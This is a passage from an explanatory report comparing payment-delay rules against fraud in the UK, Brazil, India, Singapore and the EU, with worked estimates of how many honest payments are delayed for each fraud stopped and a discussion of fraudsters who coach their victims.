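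As in a cascade, a fraudster who fools the fast first check avoids the slower ones. Some countries therefore use triggers that don't depend on a model. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Place | Trigger | Length of delay | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | until the end of the fourth business day after receipt | payer's bank | in force since October 2024 |
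| Brazil, before sending | suspicion of fraud | 30 minutes on business days from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., otherwise 60 | payer's bank, which may hold | in force |
| Brazil, after arrival | suspicion of fraud | up to 72 hours | recipient's bank, which must hold | in force |
| India, April proposal | transfer of ₹10,000 or more | one hour | fixed rule, though the payer can exempt a transfer | missing from the November draft |
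| India, November draft | transfer above the customer's own limit | up to one hour, then cancellation | a person the customer has chosen | out for comment |
| Singapore | risky change, such as a new device | at least 12 hours | fixed rule | in force |
| EU | name check on every euro transfer | no hold | payer, after any warning | in force in the euro area since October 2025 |

### The UK: up to four business days

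The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the British power. The power covers sterling transfers within the UK that the payer initiates, so it excludes most card payments. The bank must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then hold an order received on a Monday until the end of Friday, and one received on a Thursday until the end of the following Wednesday.

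The bank may use this time only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide, and it must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should. It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful or it suspects the payer too. It must also cover any interest and late-payment charges caused by the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

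The FCA's guidance requires "an objective factual foundation" for suspicion and warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one. Banks should take their fraud software's assessments into account, but the FCA doesn't say how high a score has to be. It removed a draft list of warning signs after many firms objected that the list would go out of date and push banks to delay any payment that matched it.

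British banks have a financial reason to use the power. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a transfer, and the sending and receiving banks usually split the cost.

### Brazil: a hold at each end

In Brazil, both the payer's bank and the recipient's bank can reject or hold a Pix transfer. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025), slides from a meeting with the industry, either bank must reject a transfer if it has a "well-founded suspicion" of fraud. If the payer's bank has only a "suspicion", it may wait 30 or 60 minutes before sending the money. If the recipient's bank has only a "suspicion", it must block the money on arrival. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia MED* limits this block to 72 hours.

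The hold at the recipient's end began in November 2021 and at first covered only personal accounts. The bank has to tell the recipient about the hold, as Mercado e Consumo reported when the central bank announced the measure. In September 2025, the central bank extended the hold to business accounts.

According to the slides, no objective test separates the two kinds of suspicion. Two banks could therefore give a transfer the same fraud score, and one might reject it while the other held it. The central bank planned to set criteria, and *Forum Pix* (Banco Central do Brasil, 2026) still listed both these definitions and improvements to the precautionary hold on the bank's security agenda.

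Brazil will also slow one of the ways stolen money leaves the banking system. From January 2027, Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026) will require companies to wait 24 hours after receiving a customer's funds before they send cryptocurrency to a foreign provider or to a wallet that the customer controls alone. The wait applies when a customer's transfers total more than $10,000 in a day, and to smaller transfers that the company considers risky. A company can release the funds early if it documents why.

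### India: from a compulsory hour to optional controls

The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed delaying transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more by one hour. The payer could cancel during that time, and the bank would ask for confirmation if the transfer looked unusual. Recurring payments and payments to merchants would be exempt, and customers could exempt particular transfers or recipients.

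Transfers above ₹10,000 made up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money lost. Banks largely supported the proposed one-hour delay but wanted to raise the threshold to ₹25,000, according to Angel One's *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026), an article on a broker's website that cites news reports. Since transfers above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92 percent of the losses, a ₹25,000 threshold would cover at least that share and delay fewer legitimate payments.

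Those percentages are for fraud committed before any delay existed. A fraudster who knew about the ₹10,000 threshold could ask for six transfers of ₹9,000 instead of one of ₹54,000. To prevent this, the bank would have to add up each customer's recent transfers.

The central bank's draft rules of 23 November 2026 took a different approach. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) cited reports that the central bank had dropped the compulsory one-hour delay. A week later, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit as under consideration, so the delay's future is unclear.

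Under the draft, customers could choose to name a trusted person who would have to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If that person didn't respond within an hour, the bank would cancel the transfer. This would not apply to UPI, India's popular instant-payment system. Customers would also get a "stop switch" that blocks new payments from their account. MK's *RBI draft* reports that the public can comment until 14 December 2026 and that most of the rules would apply from July 2027.

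### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore links one of its delays to changes in the account. As the Reserve Bank of India describes the rules, banks must suspend or limit outgoing transfers for at least 12 hours after events such as setting up digital banking on a new device, resetting important login details or adding a new payee. A thief who takes over an account then has to wait before emptying it, even if a fraud model would classify each payment as normal. The rule also delays legitimate customers, such as those setting up digital banking on a new phone.

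Singapore's banks must also watch for accounts being emptied quickly. If more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, the bank must either block further transfers until it reaches the customer or hold them for at least 24 hours.

The EU relies on warning the payer rather than delaying the payment. The payer sees the result of the name check before authorising the transfer, but can still send the money if the names don't match. A match also offers little protection if the fraudster has given the victim the name of the money mule who holds the account.

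In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on new payment services rules. These would extend the name check to other transfers, make banks share information about fraud, and require refunds for more victims, including people deceived by someone posing as their bank. Greater liability gives banks a reason to stop more payments, but an instant transfer still leaves them little time to investigate once the customer has authorised it.

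### Have the delays reduced fraud?

Nobody appears to have published official figures on how much fraud these delays have stopped or how many legitimate payments they have held up. The FCA expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through. In 2024 it planned to collect this data informally at first and later consult on permanent monitoring. Zeimarani and colleagues' results for Pix come from a simulation.

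SurePay, a Dutch company that sells name checks, has claimed that its check cut fraud on bank transfers in the Netherlands by 81 percent. SurePay has a financial interest in that figure, and a fall in one kind of fraud may mean that criminals switched to another.

Britain's largest banks introduced name checks in 2020, yet losses from transfers that victims were tricked into making rose by 39 percent in 2021, according to the industry body UK Finance. Losses might have risen even more without the checks, so the increase doesn't show that the checks failed.

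### How many honest payments wait for each fraud stopped

Without measurements, a bank can still estimate the trade-off:

honest payments delayed per fraud stopped = (1 − p) × f / (p × d × s).

Here p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, f the share of honest payments the bank holds, d the share of frauds it holds, and s the share of held frauds it then stops.

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 percent of the frauds and 1 percent of the honest transfers. The bank holds every flagged transfer and stops half of the frauds among them. Each day it delays 9,990 honest payments and stops 400 frauds, or about 25 honest payments delayed for each fraud stopped. The table shows how the results change with different hypothetical figures.

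| Rule | Fraud rate | Honest payments delayed | Frauds stopped | Honest payments delayed per fraud stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 80% of frauds, 1% of honest payments | 1 in 1,000 | 9,990 | 400 | 25 |
| Hold 60% of frauds, 0.2% of honest payments | 1 in 1,000 | 1,998 | 300 | 7 |
| Hold 80% of frauds, 1% of honest payments | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 40 | 250 |
| Hold everything | 1 in 1,000 | 999,000 | 500 | 1,998 |

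A stricter threshold gives up a quarter of the benefit but delays only a fifth as many honest customers. The ratio is much worse where fraud is rare, so a threshold that suits one country or type of payment may not suit another.

Attacks on the model also make the delay less worthwhile. In a study by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker got about 60 percent of fraudulent transfers past the best detector. If the bank's model caught only 40 percent of frauds, it would stop 200 a day and delay 50 honest payments for each fraud stopped.

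If the average fraud costs $500, stopping 400 a day saves $200,000, or about $20 for each honest payment delayed. The delay pays for itself if it costs less than that per honest payment, including staff. A half-hour delay might easily cost less, but a delay of four business days could hold up someone's house purchase. Firms also told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

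### When the fraudster coaches the victim

The estimate depends heavily on s, the share of held frauds that the bank stops. To stop a fraud, the bank often has to persuade the victim, but the fraudster may have warned the victim that the bank will call and explained what to say. If the bank stopped only 10 percent of the frauds it held, instead of half, it would delay 125 honest payments for each fraud it stopped.

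The Reserve Bank of India acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to exempt a transfer from the one-hour wait. In Britain, firms told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA therefore made clear that a bank may also try to dissuade the customer from paying another way.

Supporters reply that many frauds depend on urgency, so a wait gives the victim time to think. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes a British minister as saying that the extra time would help banks "break the fraudster's spell". This argument is plausible for a fake call about a relative in trouble, but less convincing for India's "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police and may keep a victim on a video call for days. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards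 must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports more than 21,900 complaints about digital arrests in the first eight months of 2026 and argues that customer controls alone can't prevent such coercion.

A delay is therefore more likely to work if someone other than the victim can act during it. India's trusted person could refuse the transfer if the victim had signed up beforehand and wasn't using UPI. In Singapore, a law in force since July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict a person's account, initially for up to 30 days, if that person refuses to believe they are being scammed.

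The recipient's bank can also investigate without the victim's cooperation. During Brazil's 72-hour hold, the bank may find that the account is new, that it has received money from several strangers, or that another victim has reported it. Coaching one victim on what to tell the bank doesn't stop earlier victims from complaining. But if the recipient is an honest shop, it may have waited three days for its money.
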